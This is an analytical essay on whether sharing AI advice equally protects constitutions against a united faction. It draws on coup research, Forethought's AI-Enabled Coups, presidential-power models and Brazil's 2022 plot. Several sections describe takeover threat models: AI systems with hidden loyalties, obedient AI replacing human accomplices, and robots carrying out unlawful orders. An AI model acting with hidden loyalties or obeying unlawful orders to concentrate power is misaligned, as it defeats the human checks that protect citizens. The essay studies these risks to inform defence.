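# Does equal access to AI advice favour a united faction over the divided defenders of a constitution?

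## The question, and what equal access to AI advice means

Researchers who study the political risks of AI worry that a small group could use it to take control of a state. They often propose sharing strong AI widely, so that the people who would have to stop such a group get the same help as the group does. The fullest statement of this view is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought.

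Equal access gives both sides the same advice, but it doesn't directly change how well each side can use it. A president with a loyal inner circle can act on a suggestion the same day. The people who could stop the president work in different institutions, follow different rules, often belong to rival parties, and must agree among themselves before they can use much of the advice they get. Equal access might therefore help the united side more. It might instead help the divided side more, because that side has a much greater need for help in reaching agreement, and AI may turn out to be good at providing it.

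### The two sides, and three ways of taking power

The *constitutional order* is the set of rules that settle who may hold public power, for how long and within what limits. The *faction* is a small group, inside or outside government, trying to take or keep power in breach of those rules. The *defenders* are the separate bodies and people able to stop the faction: courts, legislators, parties, officials, soldiers, the press, civic groups and citizens. So a general who could refuse an unlawful order is a defender even if he obeys it. Many defenders don't think of themselves as being on the same side.

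A *coup* is a sudden, unlawful seizure of executive power, as when Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende in September 1973. In a *self-coup*, a leader already in office unlawfully removes the limits on his or her own power. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, did this in April 1992, when he dissolved Congress and suspended the constitution with the army's backing. In *gradual erosion*, a government removes the limits on its own power step by step, often through formally legal acts. After winning two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, Hungary's governing party, Fidesz, wrote a new constitution, enlarged the constitutional court and lowered the retirement age for judges.

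Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups have since become rarer, and concern has moved towards erosion (Forethought calls it backsliding). The change matters for advice because erosion is less obvious than a coup. In July 2026 the academic project Bright Line Watch asked 568 political scientists to classify the United States. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 55% chose free and fair elections with only moderate checks on those in power, and 41% chose unfair, tilted elections with weak checks. Since even specialists disagree, defenders facing erosion may first have to agree that it is happening.

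### The case for sharing

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write about AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategic planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, and they say explicitly that the systems of early 2025 fell far short of this. They warn that leaders could replace human accomplices with obedient machines, and that someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people then rely on. Wide sharing mainly addresses another danger, exclusive access, where a few people have the strongest capabilities to themselves.

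Forethought expects exclusive access to come about in two steps. First, rising costs and AI that speeds up AI research would leave fewer developers at the frontier. Access to their most capable systems would then narrow to executives and senior officials, partly for legitimate reasons of safety and security. A head of state with exclusive access could use superhuman advice on law, campaigning and alliances to win elections by large margins and dismantle the checks on the office, while opponents had nothing comparable. Forethought argues that a takeover would still be hard if everyone had such capabilities, because "different actors could keep each other in check".

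Forethought's recommendations vary with the capability. It would keep military capabilities in few hands, overseen by several government bodies, and would give hacking capabilities first to the people who secure critical systems. It would share strategic capabilities with the public wherever possible, because it thinks this is unlikely to lead to catastrophe and would have considerable benefits. Where public release looks too risky, it wants board members, employees, auditors, legislators from several parties, trusted foreign governments, journalists and civic groups to have the same level of access as the head of state and the developer's executives. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly recommends sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe, and with trusted actors such as Congress and auditors when it is not.

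Much of this is hard to dispute. The constitutional order is surely better off when a faction's opponents also have a brilliant adviser than when the faction alone has one. Forethought also presents sharing as one measure among many, alongside rules for how AI may behave, audits and security, so it would be unfair to read it as claiming that shared advice is enough.

The second comparison is between a world where both sides have good AI advice and one where neither does. The claim that actors with equal capabilities could still keep each other in check depends on the balance between them surviving this change. It may survive, but if both sides gain and the faction gains more, a country could be right to share its AI equally and still end up with a weaker constitution than before. Forethought's case rests far more on the danger of exclusive access than on this second comparison, which is the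 one that needs testing.

### Same model, same compute, same ability to act

"Equal access" can mean at least three things, and a country could have one without the others.

The simplest meaning is **the same model**, where both sides can question the same AI system or equally good ones. Even then, one side may get better advice. Metaculus, a platform on which people forecast events for points and prizes, ran a tournament for AI forecasting programs in spring 2026. It entered dozens of its own programs, which gave a standard prompt to well-known commercial models. None finished in the top ten of 173 entrants, and only one reached the top twenty. The winner, according to its builder, also used commercial models, but ran several research processes in parallel and combined the results of repeated runs. What people build around a model seems to matter a good deal, although Metaculus does not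 credit the winner's success to any one part of its design.

Equal access can also mean **the same compute**. Running a trained model takes computing power, called inference compute, and having more of it lets a user run more copies at once and have them reason longer about each problem. Forethought warns in its appendix that the danger remains if many people can use a model but the compute needed to get the best from it stays concentrated. 80,000 Hours adds that when events move very fast, the people with the best AI and the most compute may be the only ones able to follow what is happening and act in their own interest. The size of this advantage is unclear and probably depends on the task. When Metaculus pooled the forecasts of its leading programs, pools of two to ten did somewhat better than the top program alone, and larger pools did worse. Weaker programs joined as the pool grew, so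 this doesn't directly measure the effect of more compute, but it is a reason to doubt that adding more machine opinions always helps.

Equal access can also mean **the same ability to act on the model's answer**. Suppose a president wants to stay in office past the legal end of the term, and the president's office and the constitutional court use the same model with the same compute. The president's staff ask for a legal defence of postponing the election and get a good one in ten minutes. The president signs a decree that evening, and ministries begin to carry it out, as they routinely do with presidential decrees. The court can get an equally good memo in ten minutes explaining why the decree is unlawful, but in many countries it cannot act until somebody with the right to sue brings a case. It must then hear both sides and vote, and the officials who have to comply with its ruling work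 for the president. The court therefore needs the cooperation of far more people than the president does before its answer can have any effect.

The example slightly understates how quickly courts can act, since some can issue an emergency order within hours. A court also has the recognised authority to declare what the law is, which the president lacks, and soldiers and officials may act on its rulings. The abilities of president and court therefore differ in kind as well as in amount. No AI policy could make them equal, because constitutions deliberately separate them, as a court that could enforce its own rulings by force would also be dangerous.

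*Equal access*, without qualification, means that both sides can use AI advisers of the same quality. Equal compute and equal ability to act are further assumptions that anyone relying on them has to state.

Two sides with the same model may not get equal help from it. Forethought wants developers to train models to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and a model that did so reliably would help the court more than the president. Forethought also concedes that there is no sharp line between some misuse and legal activity such as lobbying. Refusals would presumably help most against an open coup and least against gradual erosion, where many of the steps are lawful.

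### What AI advice can do in late 2026

There is now strong evidence that AI can be more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid to prepare and offered cash prizes for doing well. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters shifted people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, the persuaders asked people to donate to Save the Children out of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person, and AI raised about 21 pence more.

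The reason appears to be volume. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, against 54 words in about 95 seconds for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people moved, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the team contacted again five to ten months later. This would matter little to a faction that needs the public's acquiescence for a week, but a government eroding limits over a decade would have to keep the conversations going, and so would its opponents. Either might struggle to start them, because the participants were paid volunteers who typically talked for 14 minutes, and most people don't encounter political argument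 that way.

Forecasting is the nearest thing to a measured test of strategic judgement. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024, that the forecasters worked largely alone, and that some systems may simply be repeating market prices. The institute accepts that its human baseline grows less reliable with age. Good Judgment also cites a wide lead over AI by Metaculus's professional forecasters, but Metaculus's own figures no longer show one. In its spring tournament, a team of ten professionals finished narrowly ahead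 of the best AI programs over 99 questions, by a difference small enough to be chance, whereas the professionals had won the previous comparison easily. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup against human entrants for the first time.

AI forecasting has also become cheap. The Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI firm charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. One man in Texas built the Cup's winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, which a small civic group could afford.

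But strategic advice requires more than odds. A party leader deciding whether to call a general strike wants to know what will happen if the party calls one and what will happen if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did markedly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts the blog consulted still put the systems behind top superforecasters. On present evidence, AI can argue in text better than almost anyone and predict about as well as the best people, but nobody has shown whether it can plan a political campaign at that level for either side.

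### Who has the strongest systems

Some AI advice about constitutional danger is already open to everyone, so a party strategist and a local newspaper can read the same forecasts. Bright Line Watch publishes forecasts from two AI firms beside those of human forecasters. In July, both firms expected experts to rate American democracy at 56 out of 100 by the end of the year, while the human forecasters expected 51.

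Access to the strongest capabilities is less equal. 80,000 Hours notes that companies already deploy some models without releasing them to the public. Forethought expects developers to tighten such restrictions, withholding the most dangerous capabilities altogether and releasing others after a delay of months, which could be a very large gap if progress accelerates. Users also differ in how much money they have and how quickly they can make decisions. One founder told Hürriyet Daily News, in *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that hedge funds are the quickest buyers of AI forecasts because they can move fast. A rival firm has worked for the British government. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if all users had equal access, suppliers would still hold power because they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

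Equal access is therefore an assumption rather than a description of current conditions. It overstates the defenders' position when the faction is already in government or an AI company. If the plotters are outside both, restricted release might even favour the defenders. The assumption is still useful because it separates the effect of unity from the effect of better technology. If a faction gains an advantage over opponents who have the same adviser, wider sharing alone cannot remove it.

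## What a faction gains from unity, and what unity costs it

If a faction gets more than its opponents out of the same adviser, the likely reason is its unity, which here means three things. Its members share one aim, so they don't have to argue about what the advice is for. They have one chain of command, so one person's decision is enough to set the rest moving. They also keep their plan secret, so the people who could stop them may not learn of it until it has started.

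A group can have one of these without the others. Officials in a ministry share a chain of command with the minister but may not share the minister's aims. A protest movement may have a single aim but no chain of command, and it can't keep its plans secret because it recruits in public. Writers who think small groups have the advantage tend to assume that those groups have all three, but real plots often lack at least one.

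### Why a few can outmanoeuvre many

Alexander Hamilton, in *The Federalist 70* (1788), argued that the United States should have a single president instead of an executive council. He wrote that decisiveness, activity, secrecy and speed come more easily to one man than to a group, and that they weaken as the group grows. He accepted that a legislature would be slow and thought this mostly good, because disagreement there encourages deliberation and checks the majority's excesses.

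Hamilton also thought that a lone ruler was safer than a council of six to a dozen, because the public can watch one man closely and knows whom to blame. An artful leader could easily unite so small a council in a common enterprise, and its members would have more influence together than any of them had alone. His example was the decemvirs, ten men who governed Rome in the fifth century BC and usurped power. In his view, a group protects liberty only if it is too large to combine easily. By this reasoning, the most dangerous group is about the size of a faction's inner circle.

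The Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca argued in *The Ruling Class* (1896) that a hundred men acting together will beat a thousand who don't agree with one another, because the hundred can deal with the thousand one at a time. He added that the hundred find it easier to agree because there are fewer of them. A rough count supports him. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs who might quarrel or misunderstand each other, and a thousand people form 499,500, about a hundred times as many. But Mosca went too far in calling the rule of an organised minority over an unorganised majority inevitable, because majorities can organise too. Parties and unions exist partly so that a thousand people don't have to negotiate in pairs.

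Niccolò Machiavelli had made a more careful version of the argument almost four centuries earlier. In the *Discourses on Livy* (book III, chapter 11) he considers one power facing several others that are stronger in total. He puts his hopes in the single power, because with a little effort it can split the others. In his Roman example, the common people elected officials called tribunes, who could veto one another's acts. When the tribunes threatened the nobles, the nobles looked for one who was frightened, corruptible or public-spirited, and got him to block the rest. In the 1480s Venice was losing a war against a coalition of most of Italy, but it made a separate deal with the ruler of Milan and came out with new territory.

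Machiavelli adds a condition that Mosca leaves out: the single power must survive the first assault to have time to divide its opponents. Venice faced another coalition in 1508 and 1509, and Machiavelli thought it could have escaped disaster if its army had held out long enough to win over a member or two. A faction's ability to pick off its opponents therefore helps it more in a long struggle, such as the gradual erosion of a constitution, than in one where the opponents can stop it within hours.

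### The advantage of moving first

A faction already in government can also act first and leave everyone else to react. The political scientists Terry Moe and William Howell describe this advantage in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (1999). An American president can change policy by executive order without asking Congress, and the order takes effect at once. To reverse it, Congress has to get a bill through committees and through both houses in the same form, and then probably past a veto. The president only has to block the bill at one of these points. When Moe and Howell wrote, Congress had overridden about 7% of presidential vetoes.

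Members of Congress also have little reason to try. All of them would gain if Congress protected its powers, but each depends on the voters of one district or state and gains little by defending the institution. Moe and Howell expect members to judge a president's order by what it does for their constituents. A member who likes the policy will tend to support the order, even if the president had no clear authority to issue it.

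We can work through their model of the contest with invented numbers. Suppose every possible policy lies on a line from 0 to 100. The middle member of Congress wants 40 and the president wants 90. The member whose vote decides whether Congress can override a veto, called the veto pivot, wants 60. Current policy is 20.

Without executive orders, Congress passes its favourite policy, 40, and the president accepts it because he or she prefers 40 to 20. With executive orders, the president can move policy straight to 60. Congress would like to bring it back to 40, but the president vetoes the bill, and the pivot, whose favourite policy is 60, won't help to override the veto. If the president orders 90 instead, the pivot prefers 40 and helps Congress to impose it. So the president does best by moving policy as far as the pivot will tolerate.

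Moe and Howell conclude that presidents will gain power slowly and steadily, through moves that each seem moderate. They have in mind orders in areas where the law is unclear, so their model fits gradual erosion much better than it fits a president who cancels an election. They also think the model makes Congress look stronger than it is, because it leaves out the difficulty of getting hundreds of members to act together.

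The JOP Blog's *Why doesn't Congress preempt the president's unilateral policies?* raises a reasonable objection to this account. Members of Congress ought to anticipate the president's order, and if they know that policy will move whether or not they act, gridlock doesn't explain why they don't legislate first. One possible answer is that members don't foresee what the president will do, in which case good AI forecasts would help them a great deal. Another is that many of them foresee it and don't mind. Moe and Howell's account of their motives points to the second answer, and a better forecast won't prompt legislators to act if they would rather the president made the decision.

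### Plotters need other people too

All of this assumes that the faction is united, and Machiavelli doubted that most are. In his chapter on conspiracies (book III, chapter 6 of the *Discourses*), he observes that very few of the many attempted have succeeded. A man who plans alone can't be betrayed, but he can seldom do much. Once he needs others he has to trust them, and he may find one or two who would die for him, but never many. Machiavelli thought that malice, carelessness or loose talk would expose almost any plot known to more than three or four people. He also noticed that conspirators are nearly always great men or close companions of the ruler, because nobody else has the access a plot requires.

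In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh tested ideas like these on military coups. He assembled a dataset of 471 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed participants for about 300 hours. According to the historian Danny Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), Singh combined statistics on all the attempts with close studies of seven cases in Ghana and one in the Soviet Union.

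Singh calls a coup a coordination game, because each officer's best choice depends on what the others will do. Older views treated a coup either as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, or as a sort of election, in which officers join the side they prefer. But most of the officers Singh interviewed said that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers, so they joined whichever side they expected to win. Civilians thinking of joining a protest face much the same problem of predicting what others will do.

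A minority can therefore win. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes an army in which most soldiers support the incumbent but none can be sure that the others do. If a small group makes it look as though the army has already changed sides, the majority may go along with a result it dislikes. The same mechanism can work against the plotters. According to Singh, the plotters in Moscow in August 1991 had far more force than the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin. But Yeltsin's side persuaded people that the plotters were losing their troops. The plotters themselves came to doubt that anyone would obey them, and they called off the attack on parliament.

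Singh found that coup attempts are more likely to succeed when their leaders have higher rank. He divided the leaders into a top group, usually generals, a middle group of majors and colonels, and a bottom group of captains, junior officers and enlisted soldiers. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) gives his overall count as 238 successes in 471 attempts, or about half. Attempts led by the top group must therefore have succeeded more than half the time, and those led by the bottom group less than half.

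If coups were battles, we might expect the middle group to do best, because majors and colonels directly command the fighting units. Singh attributes the generals' advantage to their connections and influence, which let them convince other officers that the outcome is already settled.

Albrecht and colleagues also find that insiders are much more likely to succeed than outsiders, using newer data on 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 succeeded. They classify leaders by their place in the political elite. The 1954 coup in Egypt counts as one from the top because its leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, though only a colonel, already sat on the ruling council.

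Generals can often wait for a good moment, so some of their success in these figures may come from choosing when to try. The datasets also include only attempts, not plots whose members gave up after a few refusals, so the chance that a plot ends with its members in power must be well below one half.

Orbach accepts the coordination theory but thinks Singh leaves out too much. Starting in 1950 excludes important European and Japanese cases, and drawing seven of eight case studies from Ghana may make local conditions look universal. In July 1944 the German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler assured their colleagues that the whole army was with them, but people stopped believing this once they knew that Hitler was alive. In Tokyo in February 1936 some senior officers leaned towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. In both countries, what officers expected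 of one another depended on whom they thought soldiers would obey, so ideology mattered after all. Orbach also cites Turkey in 2016, where the plotters failed despite seizing a major television station. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties denounced the coup.

These cases suggest that a faction usually consists of a united core and a much larger group of people whose help it needs. These people have their own aims, and they can refuse to help or can reveal the faction's plans.

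### The arithmetic of secrecy

A plot becomes harder to keep secret as more people join it. If each participant independently leaks the plan with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* people leaks is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 2% risk per person, a plot of 10 stays secret with probability 0.82 and a plot of 100 with probability 0.13. A leak becomes more likely than not at 35 people.

The formula also lets us compare two ways AI might help a plot. AI advice might make everyone involved more careful, while a system that took over people's work would reduce the number of people who need to be careful.

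| Plot | Chance that nobody leaks |
|---|---|
| 100 people, 2% risk each | 0.13 |
| 100 people, 1% risk each | 0.37 |
| 100 people, 0.2% risk each | 0.82 |
| 10 people, 2% risk each | 0.82 |

Even if AI advice halved each person's risk of leaking, the plot would probably still leak. The advice would have to cut each person's risk to a tenth to protect secrecy as much as removing 90 of the 100 people would.

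The 2% is only an illustration, and Machiavelli would have thought it far too low. If a plot of four had only an even chance of staying secret, the risk per person would be about 16%. The risk also grows with time. If each person has a 2% risk of leaking every month, ten people who have to keep quiet for half a year have a 30% chance of doing so. But leaks aren't really independent. People in one regiment or one family tend to have the same loyalties and fears, so they often all stay silent together, and a large plot may be safer than the formula implies.

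The AI system that replaces the ninety people could also expose the plot, because it may keep records or its developer may notice what someone is using it for. By the same formula, though, ninety people with a 2% risk each have an 84% chance of producing at least one leak. The AI system would be worse for secrecy only if its chance of exposing the plot were higher than 84%.

Secrecy matters far less when a government erodes a constitution gradually, because it acts mostly in public. The leader still has to find people to carry out the policy.

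### Why replacing accomplices matters more than advising them

Davidson describes two ways AI could help a head of state escape the limits on the office. It could give strategic advice that opponents can't match, and it could do the work of the people the leader now depends on. Those people have scruples, so leaders have to offer them some ideology or justification, which a system that simply follows instructions doesn't need. Having to offer a justification limits how openly leaders can grab power.

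Equal access deals with the first of these but does little about the second, because even excellent advice to a court doesn't put reluctant soldiers back into units where machines have replaced them.

The armed forces are the extreme case. Forethought says human reluctance to follow unlawful orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history, and it describes a scenario in which a country could lose that check without anybody plotting. During a crisis with a rival state, military officials buy robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. If a later head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots may carry it out.

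Davidson suggests that a would-be ruler might need the loyalty of only a tenth of AI systems, if the other nine tenths did nothing during a constitutional crisis. His reasoning follows Singh's argument that a small force can win when everyone else stands aside.

This also weakens one of Hamilton's reassurances. He thought one man less dangerous than a small council partly because a man alone can't gather as much influence as he could with associates. That was a safe assumption while influence had to come from other people. A leader with a large, obedient AI workforce could have a council's reach without sharing secrets with anyone, although the public would still know whom to watch.

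Today's AI systems can't replace an army. If developers managed to train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, the faction would be in trouble, because every copy of the same system would probably refuse at the same time.

### A president's control of officials

Control over civilian officials may tighten sooner. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), argues that American presidents have always had much less control over the executive branch than its formal structure implies. Nearly three million employees make decisions every day, and no president can know what most of them are doing. Officials can delay an instruction, misread it on purpose, or not know what the president wants. Rozenshtein quotes Harry Truman's prediction that his successor, the former general Dwight Eisenhower, would say "Do this! Do that!" and nothing would happen.

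Rozenshtein expects AI to change this in two steps. First, software could read officials' emails, memos and messages and report who is following instructions. Second, the White House could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, and agencies could check each draft and recommendation against it. The president would then in effect have an opinion even on subjects no president has time to think about, such as wetland permits and organic labels. Staff would periodically check a sample of the model's answers with the president to keep it accurate.

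He insists that none of this requires superhuman AI. In an interview with Executive Functions, a publication on presidential power, he said he was talking about the next three to five years. He says the Trump administration has already begun. In early 2025 its cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, used a Meta model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. It later used AI to judge whether the work employees described was essential.

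The military lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, agrees with Rozenshtein that AI could concentrate power but disagrees about how. He expects the larger gain to come from sending information up to a single model that advises the president, with separate agents drawing on each department's data. A court or congressional committee with access to the same model could therefore still get worse answers, because it wouldn't have that data. DiNapoli also warns that a model that flatters the president could turn the Oval Office into an echo chamber.

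There is little evidence that this is already happening. Using AI to sort emails is very different from using it to control what three million people do. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports that the government's April 2026 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI in the executive branch, with 1,818 in operation or on trial. These figures show rapid adoption, but not how many of the systems make decisions or whether any passes on the president's wishes.

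Tighter control isn't in itself unconstitutional. Voters elect a president to direct the government, and an official who quietly ignores a lawful policy isn't defending the constitution. Tighter control becomes dangerous when an instruction is unlawful and the officials who would once have stalled have left, or know that software is reading their messages. Stalling can matter a good deal, as it did among some of the soldiers whom South Korea's president sent to parliament in December 2024. Cullen O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that Congress should have to approve advanced AI before the executive uses it in the functions most open to abuse. His proposal deals with this danger more directly than wider access to AI advisers would.

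### Brazil, 2022–23

In Brazil, a faction had a leader and a plan but couldn't get enough people to join. President Jair Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva by less than two percentage points. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court later found that Bolsonaro and his allies had drafted a decree to set the result aside using emergency powers, and had presented it to the commanders of the armed forces in December 2022.

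The commanders split. The court found that Admiral Almir Garnier offered the navy's support. The army commander, General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, and the head of the air force, Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior, refused. Baptista Junior testified that Freire Gomes had told Bolsonaro he would have to arrest him if he went ahead. Freire Gomes remembered a milder warning about the legal consequences. Walter Braga Netto, a retired general who had been Bolsonaro's running mate, sent messages urging allies to attack the two who had refused. Neither changed his mind, and Bolsonaro never issued the decree.

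Lula took office on 1 January 2023. A week later Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, and the army did not join them.

In September 2025 a five-judge panel of the court convicted Bolsonaro of attempting a coup and of related crimes, by four votes to one, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. It also convicted seven others, including Braga Netto and Garnier. Bolsonaro denied planning a coup and said he had only discussed options the constitution allowed. The dissenting judge, Luiz Fux, held that the court had no jurisdiction and voted to acquit him. Prosecutors had accused another general, Estevam Theophilo, of agreeing to supply troops, but in a later trial the panel acquitted him because of insufficient evidence.

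Prosecutors charged 34 people. If each had a 2% chance of exposing the plot, it would have had about an even chance of staying secret, although they didn't all know the same things. The two commanders who refused to take part didn't go public at the time, but the plan failed because of their refusal. The details came out after police had seized phones and Bolsonaro's aide Mauro Cid had agreed to cooperate in 2023. An estimate of the chance of exposure doesn't include the risk of refusal, which may be the larger risk for a faction that needs an army.

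The case doesn't settle the argument between Singh and Orbach. The two commanders may have refused on principle or because they expected the attempt to fail. Each reason would have strengthened the other, and we can't tell from their testimony how much each one mattered.

Better advice might have improved the decree's legal reasoning, but it isn't clear that this would have persuaded anyone. Freire Gomes and Baptista Junior already understood what the decree was for. Bolsonaro had appointed both men and had apparently misjudged them. A good adviser might have warned him that they would refuse, but he would still have been without the army. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can shift strangers' opinions by several points in a text conversation, but nobody has shown that it can persuade a general to risk prison.

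Advice could also have helped the defenders. An adviser could have told the two commanders how to go to the courts or Congress in December, and what protection they would have if they did. Doing so might have started the investigation months earlier and perhaps prevented the January riot.

The outcome would have been more doubtful if the army had consisted largely of machines that took their orders directly from the president. Bolsonaro would then have needed much less from General Freire Gomes, who would have had very little to refuse, however good his adviser was.

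## Four reasons why defenders fail to act together

General Freire Gomes could wreck much of Bolsonaro's plan just by refusing to join it, but few defenders are so well placed. A judge, a junior legislator or a shopkeeper who wants to stop a faction usually needs other people to act too, and those people may hold back for four different reasons. Good advice helps much more with some of these reasons than with others, so it is unhelpful here to group all four as "the collective action problem", as political writers often do.

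People most often confuse free riding with coordination. The test is what a defender would do if she were certain that all the others would act. If she would stay at home because the job would get done without her, she is free riding. If she would join in, she lacks only confidence in the others, and the problem is coordination. Such confidence doesn't help a court that has no power to carry out its own ruling, because the problem there is divided authority. It also doesn't help with a legislator who would rather see the faction win than see the other party in government, because his aims conflict with those of the other defenders.

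### Free riding

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, disputes the idea that people who share an interest will naturally work together for it. If a joint effort succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing. Each member bears the full burden of his own contribution but gets only a small part of the benefit it brings.

Suppose an unlawful decree costs 1,000 businesses $500 each, and a lawsuit funded with $100,000 would certainly overturn it. If every business paid $100, each would end up $400 better off. But if each $100 raises the chance of winning by only a tenth of a percentage point, the improvement is worth 50 cents to the business that pays for it. Each owner therefore does best by keeping the money, whatever the other 999 do, so nobody sues.

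If four large businesses share the same total loss equally, each loses $125,000. Paying a quarter of the legal bill costs a business $25,000 and raises the chance of winning by 25 percentage points, which is worth $31,250 to that business. Each of the four will therefore contribute even if it cares only about its own profit. With these figures, a dollar spent on the suit returns $5 to the group and 5/*n* dollars to the business that spends it, where *n* is the number of businesses, so contributing pays only if *n* is less than five.

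Olson gave other reasons why small groups do better. In a group of four, the others notice when one member stops paying, and they may stop too, so each has a reason to keep paying. Four people can also reach an agreement easily. Finally, some members may have more at stake than others. A business that bore 30% of the total loss would gain $150,000 from victory, so it would fund the whole suit even if the others paid nothing.

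He later asked, in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), whether people could establish a peaceful order by voluntary agreement. He expected small groups to succeed but large populations to fail despite the enormous gains for everyone, because each person bears the full burden and risk of whatever he does to help.

Moe and Howell attribute Congress's neglect of its own powers to how little each member gains by defending them. Congress is a fairly clean real example of this problem because its members meet constantly, so they can find out what the others intend, and they have the legal authority to pass a bill.

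Olson's remedy was to give contributors a benefit that non-contributors can't have, which he called a selective incentive. In his account, the American Medical Association attracted doctors with its journal and its help in malpractice cases, and could then lobby for the whole profession. Some defenders already have such incentives. A newspaper that exposes a plot gains readers and prizes, so it has a reason to investigate even if it isn't public-spirited.

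But Olson's theory predicts less collective action than we see. Millions of people vote, and crowds surrounded the tanks in Turkey in 2016, when nobody could have expected a personal gain worth the danger. Anger and duty evidently move people to act when self-interest would not. I suspect they do so more reliably on the night of a coup than during ten years of reading draft regulations and paying lawyers. If so, free riding is a bigger obstacle to resisting the gradual erosion of a constitution than to resisting a coup.

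Information does little to solve this problem. An adviser who explained the situation to the 1,000 owners would only give them a clearer reason not to pay. Lowering the cost of the suit would help much more, since any one of them would bring it alone if it cost $400.

### Coordination

Game theorists usually illustrate the coordination problem with the stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Avramopoulos (2016), in *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, describes two stable outcomes, one where everybody cooperates and one where nobody does. In each, no player can do better by changing his choice alone. Economists call the worse outcome a coordination failure. Nobody in a stag hunt wants to free ride, because a hunter who leaves the hunt loses his share of the stag.

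*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) applies this kind of reasoning to rulers who violate people's rights. In its game, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens, A and B, to survive. The ruler first decides whether to attack the rights of both groups, one, or neither. Each group then decides whether to resist without knowing what the other will do, and an attack fails only if both resist.

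The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui have tested this game in the laboratory for years. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) describes a version in which each victim of a successful attack loses 6 points and the ruler gains 3, because half of what he takes is destroyed. A group that resists also loses points, whether or not the resistance works. If we set that loss at 1 point, an attack on both groups changes their payoffs as follows, compared with being left alone.

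| | B resists | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | A −1, B −1 | A −7, B −6 |
| **A gives in** | A −6, B −7 | A −6, B −6 |

If A expects B to resist, A loses 1 by resisting and 6 by giving in, so A resists. If A expects B to give in, A loses 7 by resisting and 6 by giving in, so A gives in. B faces the same choice. It is therefore stable for both groups to resist, at a loss of 1 each, and also for both to give in, at a loss of 6 each. The groups in a country that stops its ruler may have the same wishes, strength and courage as those in a country that submits, and differ only in what they expect of each other.

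With these numbers, A should resist if it thinks the chance that B will join is above one in six. The threshold is low because A loses so little by protesting in this example. If failed resistance meant prison, A would want to be much surer that B would join.

A faction has a similar difficulty among its own supporters. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that supporters won't trust a leader's promises unless they have a court or council where they can judge him together.

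### Why everybody knowing isn't enough

Suppose every judge, general and party leader in a country reads a private letter proving that a decree is unlawful. They all know it now, but the general can't tell who else has read the letter, and a party leader who is sure that the general has read it may doubt that he knows she has read it too. If somebody reads the same letter aloud on national television, most of those doubts disappear. The unlawfulness becomes *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Each person needs a good reason to expect the others to act, and learning the fact publicly gives them a better reason than learning it privately.

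Romania in December 1989 shows how much this can matter. Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Communist dictator, addressed a huge rally in Bucharest on live television. Many Romanians already detested his government and needed no persuading. Part of the crowd began to jeer, Ceaușescu faltered, and the broadcast cut out. Viewers across the country had seen this and knew that other viewers had seen it too. He fled by helicopter the next day. Those who drove him out weren't defending a constitution. The army's change of sides probably mattered as much as the jeering, but soldiers had also been watching to see which side would win.

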